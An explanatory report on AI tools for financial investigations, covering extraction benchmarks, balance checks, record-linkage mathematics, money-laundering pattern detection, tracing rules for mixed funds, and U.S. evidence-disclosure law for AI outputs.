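A model that reads a 60-page statement all at once may return the first few hundred payments perfectly and then stop. Nothing in the returned rows shows that others are missing. Several companies that sell extraction software tested for this in 2026 and reached the same conclusion about the models, though each had an interest in the result.

*LongArray-Extract* (Reyhan, Bajor and Hao, 2026) tested models on 45 synthetic documents, 25 of them bank statements with roughly 150 to 2,200 transactions. The researchers sent each document to a model and asked for all the rows at once. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 83.1% accuracy, Gemini 3.1 Pro 47.3% and GPT-5.5 31.6%. Many systems did well on tables with fewer than about 200 rows. On longer tables, the models left out the end, took samples from the middle or returned a neatly formatted but incomplete answer. Extend,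 the company that employs the researchers, scored 99.2% with a product that splits the document into pieces, keeps track of rows that cross a boundary and checks the combined table.

In micro1's *LongExtractionBench*, which used 225 documents averaging 358 pages, GPT-5.5 returned only 52.7% of the rows in the 198 documents it completed, but 96.2% of the values in those rows were right. An analyst who checked those rows against the original pages would have found very few mistakes and would not have learned that nearly half the rows were missing. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 116 documents and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 112.

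In July, Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues tested 14 systems on 370 real and synthetic documents. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages and 27.9% on those over 50 pages. On tables with more than a thousand rows, every model that tried to answer in a single pass scored below 10%. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 scored 87.8% on the same tables, and Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 78.9%. These agents could go back to the document, write a program to read the repeated rows and test its output.

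| Test | Documents | Models asked for everything at once | Systems that worked in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reyhan and colleagues | 45 synthetic, including 25 bank statements | 31.1% to 83.1% accuracy | 99.2% for Extend's own product |
| micro1 | 225, averaging 358 pages | 48.6% to 70.7% of rows, in completed documents | 99.6% for Reducto |
| Zhang and colleagues | Tables of more than 1,000 rows | Below 10% | 78.9% and 87.8% for coding agents; 95.9% for LlamaExtract |

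The vendors' own scores deserve less trust than the gap between the columns. Reducto commissioned the micro1 test and ranked first in it. LlamaIndex, which employs Zhang and colleagues, sells LlamaExtract and ranked first in its own test in July. A version of Extend's product scored 24.8% on the largest tables in that test, compared with an average of 99.2% in Extend's own test. Each vendor may simply have tested what its product does best.

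The lesson for investigators is to send pages in small batches and count the rows. But dividing the pages carelessly can make a payment disappear or appear twice if its description runs from one page to the next and the software handles those pages separately.

### Hard documents, scans and handwriting

The newest models do very well on ordinary tables. ParseBench-2, published in November 2026, tested 44 configurations of models and products on 4,317 pages. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94.1 out of 100 on tables, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 92.8. LlamaParse scored slightly higher, at 94.6, though LlamaIndex sells it and LlamaIndex employees did the testing.

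Doulcet and colleagues also found that output containing a serious mistake can still score highly. Older scoring methods compare the whole page with the correct text, so one wrong digit barely lowers the score. On one page, a configuration of Mistral OCR 4.1 added a table of percentages that was not in the document. An older measure gave that output 98.6, the same score as a faithful copy of the page. The new measure, which penalizes errors that could mislead a reader more heavily, gave it 58.7 and the faithful copy 100. A buyer who knows only that a tool is "98% accurate" therefore needs to ask how the vendor calculated that figure.

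*ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, created because many systems now score above 95% on the existing ones. It uses 100 synthetic documents full of charts, diagrams, special definitions and rules that change the meaning of a table. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 extracted 61 of them without error, and Codex with GPT-6 Astra extracted 59. Their average scores for individual values were 93.1% and 96.3%. The documents are deliberately more difficult than ordinary paperwork, so these figures are a poor guide to performance on a plain bank statement, but a famous person's finances may well include trusts, funds and amended filings.

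One document was a report of share holdings followed by several amendments. A note on page 2 explained that a "restatement" replaces all the earlier tables. A system that overlooked the note and used the original table would get 308 of 3,986 fields wrong, even though it had copied every figure accurately. No comparison of a row with its source page would reveal the mistake, because the figure really is on that page. In another document, GPT-6 Astra read who owned what from diagrams in handwriting, took the funding amounts from separate tables and worked out how the money passed through the structure. A financial investigator could spend days on a real version of that. (The "handwriting" was a computer font, which is easier to read than the real thing.)

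The three highest-scoring systems often failed on different documents, and for 84 of the 100 documents, at least one of the three got everything right. Running two systems and comparing their output would therefore reveal many errors that neither reveals alone. But it would roughly double the cost, and the two could still agree on a wrong answer.

Poor scans lower the scores further. In *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), the parser Logics-Parsing-v2 scored 94.2 on clean pages and 87.6 on real-world ones. When text is too damaged to read, a traditional program tends to return gibberish, which readers can see is wrong. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of old Uruguayan documents, warns that a vision-language model may instead produce fluent text that isn't in the document.

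In the July test, scores on real forms and other documents containing handwriting varied widely by system. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 93.6%, while Claude Code with Opus 4.8 scored 74.7%. These scores include printed fields, so accuracy on the handwriting alone could be lower. Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, an open-weight model, scored 92.3% on the same documents and 92.0% on scanned pages, but only 1.3% on tables with more than a thousand rows. On dense forms, some systems invented values for boxes that the person had left blank.

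On cheques, errors are more common in some fields than in others. In the test by Patel and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 0.970 on amounts, 0.870 on payees and 0.772 on dates. The commercial models often returned every date-like string on the cheque instead of just the relevant one. GPT-5 got all four fields right on only 41.7% of the cheques, and no commercial system did so on even half of them.

### Checking the figures against the balance

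Bank statements allow a check for some of these errors, because the opening balance plus the money in, minus the money out, must equal the closing balance. Suppose a statement opens at $12,400 and shows one credit of $3,000 and two debits, of $1,250 and $480. If the software misreads the $1,250 as $7,250, the calculated closing balance will be $7,670 instead of the $13,670 printed on the statement.

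| | Correct reading | With the misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Opening balance | 12,400 | 12,400 |
| Credit | +3,000 | +3,000 |
| Debit | −1,250 | −7,250 |
| Debit | −480 | −480 |
| Calculated closing balance | 13,670 | 7,670 |
| Closing balance on the page | 13,670 | 13,670 |

The calculated balance is $6,000 too low, so the software can flag the statement for a person to check. It can't yet identify the error, because the calculated balance would also be $7,670 if the software had read every figure correctly but put the $3,000 credit in the debit column. Many statements print a running balance after each payment or each day, and repeating the calculation at those points narrows the search to a line or two.

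The same arithmetic catches most skipped and duplicated rows, so it is a good defence against the failures on long tables. It can also find missing statements, because each month's opening balance should match the previous month's closing balance. The check needs to be ordinary code that takes the closing balance from the page. If a language model produces both the payments and the total, its figures may agree with each other but not with the document. *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar system for company accounts that finds and extracts the balance sheet, income statement and cash flow statement, then validates the figures within each one.

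The check does not catch a wrong payee. If the $1,250 went to J. Marin and the software wrote J. Martin, the statement still closes at $13,670, but the payment is attributed to the wrong person. The check also misses wrong dates, wrong reference numbers, and two errors that cancel out, such as skipping both a fee and its refund. If a program misses a change from dollars to thousands of dollars, every figure is too small by the same factor and the sum still works. Invoices can be tested in a similar way, since the lines should add up to the total. A single cheque or wire record has nothing to add up, but investigators can compare it with the other bank's record of the payment, if they have it.

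### What 99.5% accuracy means for a million rows

Imagine a database of a million payments with four fields each: date, amount, payer and payee. If the software gets 99.5% of the fields right, which is slightly better than Extend's score for its own product, the calculation is short:

- 1,000,000 rows × 4 fields = 4,000,000 fields
- 4,000,000 × 0.5% = 20,000 wrong fields
- Chance that all four fields in a row are right = 0.995⁴ ≈ 98%
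- Rows with at least one error ≈ 2%, or about 20,000

The last two lines assume that errors are independent. In practice they cluster, since a blurred page can spoil several fields in the same row. If every bad row had all four fields wrong, there would be only 5,000 bad rows. This is why field scores can differ so much from scores for whole records. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) reports the two separately, and counts a document as wrong if any field is wrong.

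If the errors were spread evenly, 5,000 of the 20,000 would be wrong amounts, and the balance check would expose most of those from bank statements. The other 15,000 or so would be wrong dates and names. The cheque results suggest that dates and names would make up an even larger share of the errors, because the systems read amounts better than payees or dates. These errors also do the most harm in an investigation. A slightly wrong total may not matter, but recording the wrong person as the payee can send agents after someone with no connection to the case.

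Some clusters of errors are fairly easy to correct. If the software swaps the day and month for one bank, it may produce 8,000 wrong dates, but once someone spots the pattern, a developer can correct them all with one line of code. A misread name that occurs once in a million rows is much harder to find. Checking a random sample can show roughly how many such errors remain, but it won't find most of them.

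## Identifying people and tracing money

A table of payments lists names and account numbers but does not show which belong to the same person. "J. Marin", "Juan Marín" and "Marin Holdings" may all lead to one man, or they may be three unrelated customers. Investigators must work this out before they can total what a suspect received or chart whom he paid. This task is called identity resolution, and it is the use of AI that Hatch singled out.

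HSI has not published its method. ExecutiveGov reported that Shawn Fallah, the HSI official who described the Athena tools, was due to speak in November 2026 about "entity resolution", another name for the same task, and about linking financial, travel and social media data. Other agencies and researchers have published a lot about how such matching works and fails.

### The odds that two records match

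In Hatch's haystack analogy, only one of the 100 needles is the right person. The standard way to find that person is a method the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969. It compares two records field by field and calculates how much each agreement should count toward a match.

For each field, m is how often the field agrees when both records belong to the same person, and u is how often it agrees when they belong to different people. *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to the free matching program Splink, describes m as a measure of data quality and u as a measure of coincidence. Dates of birth might agree in 98% of true matches, with typing errors accounting for the rest. Sex agrees by chance in about half of all non-matches, so agreement on sex is weak evidence. Each agreement multiplies the odds of a match by m/u.

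Suppose investigators have 100 records under a suspect's name and only one is his. Before they compare anything else, the odds that any one record is his are 1 to 99. The frequencies below are invented.

| Evidence | m | u | m/u | Odds of a match | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | – | – | – | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| City also agrees | 0.9 | 0.05 | 18 | 18 to 99 | 15% |
| Phone number also agrees | 0.8 | 0.001 | 800 | 14,400 to 99 | 99% |

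The matching city raises the probability only a little, because many people live in the same city. Nearly all of the increase comes from the matching phone number. If the phone numbers had differed, the multiplier would have been 0.2/0.999, or about 0.2, and the probability would have dropped from 15% to about 3.5%, rather than to zero, because people change their numbers.

The starting odds matter as much as the evidence. If the suspect's record is one of a million instead of one of 100, the same two agreements give odds of 14,400 to 999,999, or a probability of 1.4%. Evidence that makes a match almost certain on a short list of candidates can therefore leave it unlikely in a large database.

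Multiplying the fields together also assumes they are independent, but they are not independent within families. A father and son may have the same name, city and home phone. If the other candidate is a relative, the chance that the phone numbers agree might be 0.3 instead of 0.001. A matching phone number then multiplies the odds by less than 3, and the probability rises from 15% to only 33%, while software that still uses 0.001 will report 99%.

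Fellegi and Sunter's procedure sorts the pairs into matches, non-matches and an uncertain group for a person to review. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) explains that, for any two chosen error rates, the procedure sends as few pairs as possible to the reviewer. Some agencies use a single cut-off instead. In Britain, the Ministry of Justice's *Splink Master Record* describes a system that compares people's records across prisons, probation and the courts, treats every pair above a set match probability as one person, and gives that person a new identifier.

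The method lets an analyst see how much each field contributed to the match probability. Splink's guide gives an example of two records with a match probability of 99.9%, even though the dates of birth and the cities both counted against a match, because the email address outweighed them. An analyst who sees that breakdown, and not only the 99.9%, has a reason to ask whether two people shared an email account.

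### False merges and false splits

A false merge treats two people as one, which in a financial case adds a stranger's payments to the suspect's total. A false split treats one person as two, which hides patterns in that person's activity. If a man makes ten cash deposits of $9,000 and the software divides them evenly between two identities, each appears to have made only five. Text-recognition errors in names and dates cause more false splits because they make two records of the same person less likely to agree.

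Lowering one kind of error usually raises the other, and a simulation of the German census shows how lopsided the result can be. Schnell and Weiand (2026), in *The Illusion of an Automated German Census*, simulated a population of 80 million and used Splink to link its residents to a second official register. They set the program to avoid false links, as German statisticians customarily do. It matched people by name, date of birth and sex in a register with out-of-date entries, some duplicates and no identification numbers. At the simulation's lowest level of data errors, it made about 22,000 false links and missed 2.76 million true ones. Adding place of birth cut the missed links to 1.08 million.

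Identifying people is difficult partly because, in a large enough population, somebody else is likely to have nearly the same details, so a small error in a record can make it resemble the wrong person as much as the right one. Manual review is also hard to scale. Schnell and Weiand estimated that checking 450,000 unclear cases at 15 minutes each would occupy about 66 people for a year. An HSI case is far smaller, but its review time also grows with the number of unclear matches.

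Common names cause false merges even in short lists. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) describes two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons who have the same name. A rule-based program gave the pair a match score of 0.98 out of 1, although the men have different national identity numbers and different fathers. A better program gives less weight to agreement on a common name than on a rare one, because u, the probability that two different people's records agree by chance, is higher. Chance agreement is a thousand times more likely on a name that one person in 100 has than on a name that one in 100,000 has.

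Merges can also spread. If software links record A to B and B to C, it may put all three under one person without comparing A with C. One record that combines a father's address with his son's date of birth can join their bank histories. An analyst who checks each link separately may find both reasonable.

### What language models add

Traditional matching programs compare spelling, so they make mistakes when different spellings mean the same thing. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, notes that a common similarity measure gives "Robert" and "Roberta" a score of 0.97 but "Robert" and "Bob" a score of 0.50. A language model has learned from its training text that Bob is short for Robert.

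That knowledge made little difference on clean records. Dasanaike took North Carolina voters who had changed address and used their names and birth years to look for them among a million voters. His own method combines small language models with spelling comparisons. It linked nearly every voter correctly, but so did Splink and a similar program called fastLink. His method was much better when names were in different scripts, such as Russian and English, where the older programs found few matches. In a separate simulation, it also did better when first and last names were swapped or a company's name was abbreviated. Different scripts, swapped names and abbreviations are all common in international payments.

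But the older programs Splink and fastLink did better than Dasanaike's method in one test, when each program had to use a standard cut-off instead of one tuned on labelled examples. Dasanaike had removed the correct record for one voter in five, so the right answer for those voters was "no match". Investigators face a similar problem because they often search a bank's files for someone who was never a customer, and a program that tends to pick the nearest name will produce a false merge.

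Smith and colleagues tested general-purpose language models on pairs of records from sanctions lists, company registers and lists of politicians. GPT-4o had an F1 score of 99.0%, a model small enough to run locally scored 98.2%, and a rule-based program scored 91.3%. These scores look better than they are because about 77% of the pairs were true matches, so a program that answered "same" every time would have scored 87%.

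The published breakdown of errors is more useful to an investigator. Of the pairs that were not matches, the rule-based program wrongly merged about 62% and GPT-4o about 4%. OpenSanctions, which runs the program, sets it to catch every possible match and has analysts reject the false ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model, wrongly merged fewer than 3% but missed about 8% of the true matches, while GPT-4o missed about 1%. These models are now old, and current ones may well do better.

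The results also depended on the instructions. Smith and colleagues told the models to look for conflicts, ignore missing information, and answer "same" unless they found proof of a difference. That suits a bank that must not miss a sanctioned customer. Before attaching payments to a suspect, HSI would probably want the models to answer "different" unless they found proof of a match. Otherwise, two records with the same name and little else would be treated as the same person, because they contain nothing that could conflict. Half the records in the collection had five or fewer fields filled in.

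In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Federal Reserve economists Allen and Hatfield (2025) found a similar improvement with companies. They asked models whether pairs of organisation names or street addresses matched. For example, "Havin Bank Ltd" should match "Havin Bank Limited" but not "Haven Banking Co." On average, the larger models produced 92% fewer false alarms than the best spelling-based method and found 11% more true matches. GPT-4o wrote the altered names and addresses, so the test may have missed the variations that real clerks and criminals come up with. The test also left out the names of individuals, which are harder to match because the lists contain so many transliterations.

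The language models took about 0.45 seconds per comparison, while the spelling-based methods completed all 400 comparisons in a speed test in about seven milliseconds. Hatch said that a single drug cartel may employ more than 25,000 people, according to MeriTalk's *AI is Saving Federal Agents Months of Work, DHS Official Says*. With one record per person, there would be about 312 million pairs to compare. At the measured speeds, making one comparison at a time, the spelling-based methods would take about an hour and a half and a language model nearly four and a half years.

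Matching programs therefore avoid most comparisons by "blocking", or comparing only records that share a detail such as a birth year. But a wrong birth year can keep two records of the same person from being compared. Schnell and Weiand reduced this risk by using up to eight blocking rules and comparing any pair that satisfied at least one.

Allen and Hatfield also cut the running time by 45%, with no loss of accuracy, by using a language model only for doubtful pairs and the spelling-based method for the rest. HSI could also send any pairs that remain doubtful to an analyst.

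Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scale and Generation*, trained three sizes of the same small model family to match products, publications, books and films. The larger models relied more on shortcuts, meaning clues that happened to work in the training data, and sometimes did worse on test data that differed from it. The study did not test financial records, but an agency that trains a matcher on one case and uses it on the next could have the same problem.

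### From payments to a graph

Once the records are linked to people, software can build a transaction graph, in which each person or account is a point and each payment is a line with a direction, an amount and a date. Hatch's team may have done this when it "mapped" some transactions, though he could have meant a simpler chart.

The graph helps because many laundering payments look ordinary on their own. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) points out that many laundering typologies are patterns across several connected transfers. In a "fan-out", for example, one account pays many others. In a "gather-scatter", money from many accounts collects in one and then spreads out again.

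*Untangling Laundered Funds* (Spensley, 2023) describes the usual three stages of laundering. Criminals place money in the financial system, layer it through transactions that hide its origin, and then integrate it into the lawful economy. Structuring deposits is a way to place cash. Pass-through accounts and circular payments add layers, and shell companies, which exist mainly on paper, can help with all three stages.

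| Typology | What software searches for | Lawful activity that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Structuring deposits | Several cash deposits just below the reporting threshold within a few days, by one person or a connected group | A restaurant paying in its takings |
| Pass-through account | Money that arrives and leaves almost in full within a day or two | A law firm holding a client's money until a house sale closes |
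| Circular payments | A chain of payments that returns to the account where it began | Loans between companies in the same group |
| Shell company | Large sums in and out, with no wages, rent or tax, and perhaps a director or address in common with other companies | A holding company that owns one building |

To find circular payments, the software starts at an account, lists everyone it paid, then everyone they paid, and continues until a chain comes back to the start or reaches a set length. The number of chains grows quickly. If every account paid 20 others, a single starting account would have 3.2 million chains of five payments. The software can discard most of them by requiring the payments to be in date order and each to be, say, at least 80% of the one before.

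Launderers vary the number of accounts and the timing of payments, so a search for one exact pattern will miss many cases. *BlazingAML* (2026) describes a system that breaks complicated patterns into stages, which makes looser searches practical on very large payment graphs. The system then counts how many known patterns each payment belongs to, and a separate program uses those counts to flag suspicious payments.

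Every search depends on the accuracy of the earlier work. If the software misses one payment on a scanned page, a circle of five payments becomes a chain of four that doesn't lead back to its start. A false split can also break a circle, and a false merge can create one that never existed.

The shell company search needs bank records and company registers, which list directors and addresses. The software has to determine whether the J. Marin who directs one company is the Juan Marín who directs another. Many companies use the same formation agent's address, so a shared address alone is weak evidence that two companies are connected.

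### A typology as a workflow

When Hatch asked vendors to help him build "a typology into a workflow", he was asking for something between a written description of a crime and a finished search. An experienced agent knows what structuring deposits looks like. A workflow turns that knowledge into steps that software can repeat on the next case. For structuring deposits, the steps might be:

1. Select every cash deposit below the reporting threshold.
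2. Group the deposits by person, using the resolved identities, so that one man with four accounts counts once.
3. Flag anyone whose deposits over five days add up to more than the threshold.
4. Check whether most of the money left for another account within the following week.
5. Show each result to an analyst with the deposit slips and the identity matches behind it, and record whether the analyst accepts it.

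Each number is a choice that someone has to be able to defend. A five-day window will miss a person who spaces the deposits six days apart, but a 30-day window will flag more restaurants. A workflow with visible settings lets an investigator try both windows and see what changes.

Ordinary code can carry out the first four steps. A language model is more useful for helping an analyst write that code, or for reading material that may explain an alert, such as an invoice. If investigators relied on the model alone to identify suspected structuring of deposits, they would have a harder time explaining why it flagged one customer and not another.

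DHS, HSI's parent department, has also supported research on detecting financial crime. George Mason University's *Combating Dynamic and Networked Financial Crimes* proposes a system that would find patterns in transactions, explain its alerts and let DHS analysts refine them. It lists ICE among the agencies that could benefit. The project summary contains no results and lists only one product, a kickoff presentation.

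### False alarms and simulated criminals

Banks have run automated searches for money laundering for years, mostly with fixed rules, and most of the alerts are wrong. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* describes alert volumes "dominated by false positives" that overwhelm compliance staff. *BlazingAML* reports the same problem and adds that the rules miss sophisticated schemes with several stages.

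This is largely because laundering is rare. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is laundering, and a program catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of lawful payments. In a million payments, it will flag 900 that are laundering and 9,990 that are lawful, so only about 8% of its alerts are right. Adding a graph can lower the 1% false alarm rate, but it does not remove the problem.

HSI has an advantage over a bank because it already has a suspect. If one in 20 of the suspect's payments is laundering, then out of a million payments the same program will flag 45,000 laundering payments and 9,500 lawful ones, and about 83% of its alerts will be right. This assumes that the program still flags only 1% of lawful payments. It may flag more, because a suspect's lawful payments often pass through the same companies and accounts as the criminal ones and so form similar patterns.

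Researchers have proposed several newer methods for detecting money laundering. *GARG-AML against Smurfing* (2025) presents an interpretable graph method for finding smurfing, in which many people move small amounts for one criminal. *Amatriciana* (2025) uses a graph neural network, a machine-learning model that learns from the connections between accounts, and also uses the timing of payments. Both cite the same 2023 work on synthetic transactions for training and testing such models. Researchers rely on synthetic data because banks rarely release customers' records, and even the banks don't know about all the laundering in them.

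High scores on synthetic data are hard to interpret. The designer of a simulation decides how its criminals behave, often by planting circles and fan-outs among the ordinary payments. A program that searches for those patterns will do well, but the test cannot show whether it would find a method the designer had not thought of. Simulated accounts also usually have clean, unique numbers. Hatch's team had to deal with terabytes of mixed records before it could map anything, so its errors would include misread payments and mistaken identities, which such a test does not measure. *TransXion* (2026) offers a new benchmark intended to be more realistic, which suggests that researchers also see these limits.

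The only published figures for HSI itself come from Fallah. He told ExecutiveGov that narcotics and financial cases that used Athena in fiscal 2025 had around 60% more seizures and about 30% more arrests. Agents may have used Athena on their bigger cases, which would have led to more of both anyway. ExecutiveGov did not report how HSI made the comparison. The figures also leave out the time agents spent on unproductive leads.

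### Which money bought the property

A graph can show that criminal money entered an account and that a payment later left it. If lawful money went into the same account, no data can show which dollars were spent, because a bank balance is a single number. Investigators have to choose a rule for deciding how much of the payment to count as criminal money.

Suppose $60,000 of criminal money enters an empty account, followed by $40,000 of lawful money. The owner then spends $50,000 on property. Three common rules give very different answers:

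| Rule | Criminal money in the property | Criminal money left in the account |
|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Proportional sharing | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Lawful money spent first | $10,000 | $50,000 |

Under first in, first out, the $60,000 of criminal money arrived first, so it covers the whole purchase. Under proportional sharing, criminal money covers 60% of the purchase because it made up 60% of the balance. If lawful money goes first, the $40,000 runs out and criminal money covers the remaining $10,000.

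American judges have used similar rules under names that can mislead. The Second Circuit's *United States of America v. Banco Cafetero Panama* (1986), a case about seizing drug money from bank accounts, discusses "drugs-in, first-out", an averaging rule, and "drugs-in, last-out". Drugs-in, first-out gives the same answer as first in, first out in the example, but only because the criminal money arrived first. If the lawful $40,000 had arrived first, first in, first out would trace $10,000 of the purchase to crime, while drugs-in, first-out would trace all $50,000. A program that treats the two rules as the same will give the wrong answer whenever the lawful money arrived first.

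The court let the government choose between drugs-in, first-out and drugs-in, last-out when showing that it had grounds to seize the money. In the example, that choice would let the government pursue either $50,000 in the property under one rule or $50,000 in the account under the other. Software that applied the first rule to the property and the second to the account would report $100,000 of criminal money when only $60,000 ever existed.

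Sometimes a court can trace money from the facts alone, without applying a rule. The judges gave the hypothetical example of someone who deposits a $175 insurance cheque into an account that already holds $100 of drug money, then pays a $175 car repair bill the next day. A court could reasonably conclude that the insurance money paid for the repairs. Tracing software that works only from dates and amounts would miss this connection unless an analyst could override the rule and record why.

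The choice of rule can also decide whether there was a crime. One federal money-laundering law covers transactions in more than $10,000 of criminal money. Spensley found that most federal appeals courts did not make prosecutors trace the money through a mixed account, but the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, did. According to KYC360, a website on financial crime, that court presumes that criminal money leaves the account last. The property in the example would then contain exactly $10,000 of criminal money, which does not exceed the law's threshold. Spensley argued that courts should adopt proportional sharing, which would put the figure at $30,000.

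Tracing software must therefore state its rule beside every figure and apply it consistently across accounts. Suppose the seller of the property puts the $50,000 into an account with $50,000 of other, lawful money. Under proportional sharing, 30% of the new balance is criminal. If the rule treats lawful money as leaving first, only 10% is criminal, and the seller could spend $90,000 before spending any criminal money. After the money passes through several more accounts, the choice of rule may affect the result more than the payments do.

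The software also has to record the order of the payments, which bank statements do not always show. If the $40,000 deposit and the $50,000 purchase have the same date and no times, either could have come first. If the purchase came first, the account held only criminal money at the time, and the full $50,000 counts as criminal money under all three rules.

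## What must be disclosed and proved in court

Investigators can use a chart of payments to persuade a judge to grant a search warrant and, later, a jury to convict. A search warrant requires probable cause, which the Supreme Court described in *Illinois v. Gates* (1983) as a "fair probability" that a search will turn up evidence of a crime in a particular place. An arrest requires a similar level of suspicion that the person committed a crime. Both standards are well below proof beyond reasonable doubt, which a conviction requires.

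If software attributes a payment to the wrong person, the error could help agents get a warrant to search that person's home, and the person may have no remedy. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a defendant who challenges the sworn statement behind a warrant must show that the agent lied or was reckless about the truth, and that the statement would not have justified the search without the false information. An honest mistake is not enough. Courts have not settled whether an agent who repeats an unchecked AI result is reckless or only careless.

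### HSI's customs powers

Hatch contrasted HSI with Customs and Border Protection and the Coast Guard, which he said have special authorities that do not require probable cause. Both agencies do have some such authorities. Customs officers can search a traveller's car at the border without any suspicion, and the Coast Guard can board an American vessel at sea to inspect it.

But HSI agents are customs officers too. In its privacy assessment of RAVEn, DHS described HSI as using "unique immigration and customs legal authorities" and listed section 1509 of the customs code, which lets officials demand import records by issuing a summons themselves, without going to a judge or showing probable cause. HSI agents can also use the border search power, including on phones, although appeals courts disagree about how much suspicion a detailed phone search requires. Grand jury subpoenas for bank records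 do not require probable cause either.

Hatch's contrast better describes where the work ends up. Much of Customs and Border Protection's work ends at the border, when an officer lets a shipment in or turns it away. HSI's investigations are supposed to end in a prosecution, and prosecutors must follow rules on disclosing evidence no matter which agency gathered it. If the Coast Guard finds cocaine on a boat and prosecutors charge the crew, the same rules apply to the Coast Guard's records. The criminal disclosure rules do not apply when HSI's analysis goes to an immigration court, because the proceedings there are civil.

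### What prosecutors must hand over

Federal prosecutors have four main duties, which come from different sources and apply at different times.

Rule 16 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure covers most documents and data. According to the text in CustomsMobile's *Rule 16. Discovery and Inspection*, a defendant who asks can inspect and copy items in the government's possession, custody or control if they are material to preparing the defence, if prosecutors plan to use them in their main case at trial, or if they came from the defendant. A defendant whose laptop HSI seized can therefore get a copy of everything on it without explaining why. The rule also covers reports of scientific tests, and it requires each expert witness to sign a disclosure that completely states their opinions and "the bases and reasons for them". If prosecutors find more material later, they must promptly disclose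 it. A judge can respond to a breach by delaying the trial or excluding the evidence.

Rule 16 has a large exception for reports, memoranda and other internal documents that government lawyers or agents made while investigating or prosecuting the case. The exception covers these documents when a defendant requests them only because they would help prepare the defence, but it does not cover test reports or expert disclosures.

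Under the Jencks Act of 1957, once a prosecution witness has testified, the defence can demand any earlier statement by that witness that the government holds and that relates to the testimony. "Statement" here means only something the witness wrote and signed or otherwise adopted, a nearly word-for-word recording of what the witness said, or grand jury testimony. Rule 26.2 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure imposes the same duty and extends it to defence witnesses other than the defendant. If the government refuses to comply, the judge must strike the witness's testimony or, where justice requires it, declare a mistrial.

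The other two duties come from the Constitution. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors had withheld a statement in which John Brady's accomplice admitted to doing the killing himself. The Supreme Court held that withholding evidence favourable to the accused violates due process if the evidence is material to guilt or punishment, whether or not the prosecutor acted in good faith. Under later cases, evidence is material if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result.

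*Giglio v. United States* (1972) applied the same principle to evidence that undermines a witness. The main witness against John Giglio was a bank teller who had helped to cash forged money orders. One prosecutor had promised the teller that he would not be charged, but another, who did not know about the promise, tried the case. The Supreme Court still ordered a new trial, because a promise by one prosecutor counted as a promise by the government. In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), the Court added that prosecutors have a duty to find out what the investigators working on the case know. So under *Brady*, a prosecutor who never asked HSI what its software produced cannot use that as an excuse for failing to disclose it.

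### Prompts, outputs and logs

Hatch's remark that AI inputs and outputs are subject to discovery is sensible as a warning to vendors and staff, but too broad as a statement of law. Each duty reaches some of this material and leaves out the rest:

| Material | Rule 16 | Jencks Act and Rule 26.2 | *Brady* and *Giglio* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart that prosecutors will show the jury | Yes, on request | Perhaps, if the witness made or adopted it | If it is favourable and material |
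| Prompts an analyst typed | Probably exempt, unless an expert's opinion rests on them | Unsettled, and only if the analyst testifies | If they are favourable and material |
| AI draft of an agent's report | Probably exempt | If the agent adopted it and testifies | If it is favourable and material |
| Test showing that the tool misses payments | Arguable, as a scientific test | Only if a witness wrote or adopted it | If it is material |
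| Discarded chart that points to another suspect | Probably exempt | Perhaps, if its maker testifies | If it is material |

The prompts are the hardest item. If an analyst typed "List every payment to Acme Holdings", a judge might not regard that instruction as a statement about the facts. But if she typed "Marin controls Acme, find the payments that prove it", she made a factual claim in writing, and the defence would have a good argument for getting it under the Jencks Act once she had testified. It might also be *Giglio* material, since it suggests that she had decided on the answer before she saw the data.

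Rule 16's exception is for documents "made by" a government lawyer or agent, but software writes logs automatically. A defence lawyer could argue that the exception does not apply to a log, while a prosecutor could reply that the agent made the log by using the tool. If the log is on a software company's servers, the parties may also argue about whether it is within the government's control.

Only Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), a law firm's survey from October, indicates how much case law exists on the related question of whether an expert's AI prompts and related work can enter the record. It found that only a handful of courts had addressed the question, and that they were doing so under the existing rules.

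Timing also limits disclosure. The Jencks Act applies only after a witness has testified, and more than nine in ten federal convictions come from guilty pleas, so in most cases no witness testifies. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not require prosecutors to disclose evidence that undermines their witnesses before a defendant agrees to plead guilty. A defendant may therefore plead guilty because of an AI-built chart without learning that the tool did badly in tests. Many prosecutors voluntarily disclose more than the law requires, and earlier.

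HSI may also have deleted the material. DHS's plan for RAVEn classed analytical products that staff did not use, or that produced no lead, as "intermediary records" to be deleted when no longer needed. A chart that pointed away from the eventual defendant could easily fit that description. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), the Supreme Court held that losing evidence that might have helped the defence violates due process only if the police acted in bad faith. Routine deletion under an approved schedule would rarely count as bad faith, so HSI's decisions about what to keep protect the defence more than any later court remedy can.

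### Payments the software missed

Suppose prosecutors say that Juan Marín received $300,000 from Acme Holdings as his share of a fraud, and their chart shows the payment. Six months earlier, Marín had lent Acme $300,000. The loan appears on one scanned page, which the software skipped. Every payment on the chart is accurate and every source link works, but because the loan is missing, its repayment looks like the proceeds of a crime.

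The scanned page is favourable to Marín, and it could well be material, because the jury might acquit him if it saw the loan. It would not matter under *Brady* that the omission was an accident. micro1's test of long documents found that extraction software is prone to this kind of error, and an analyst who checks only the payments on the chart would miss the loan.

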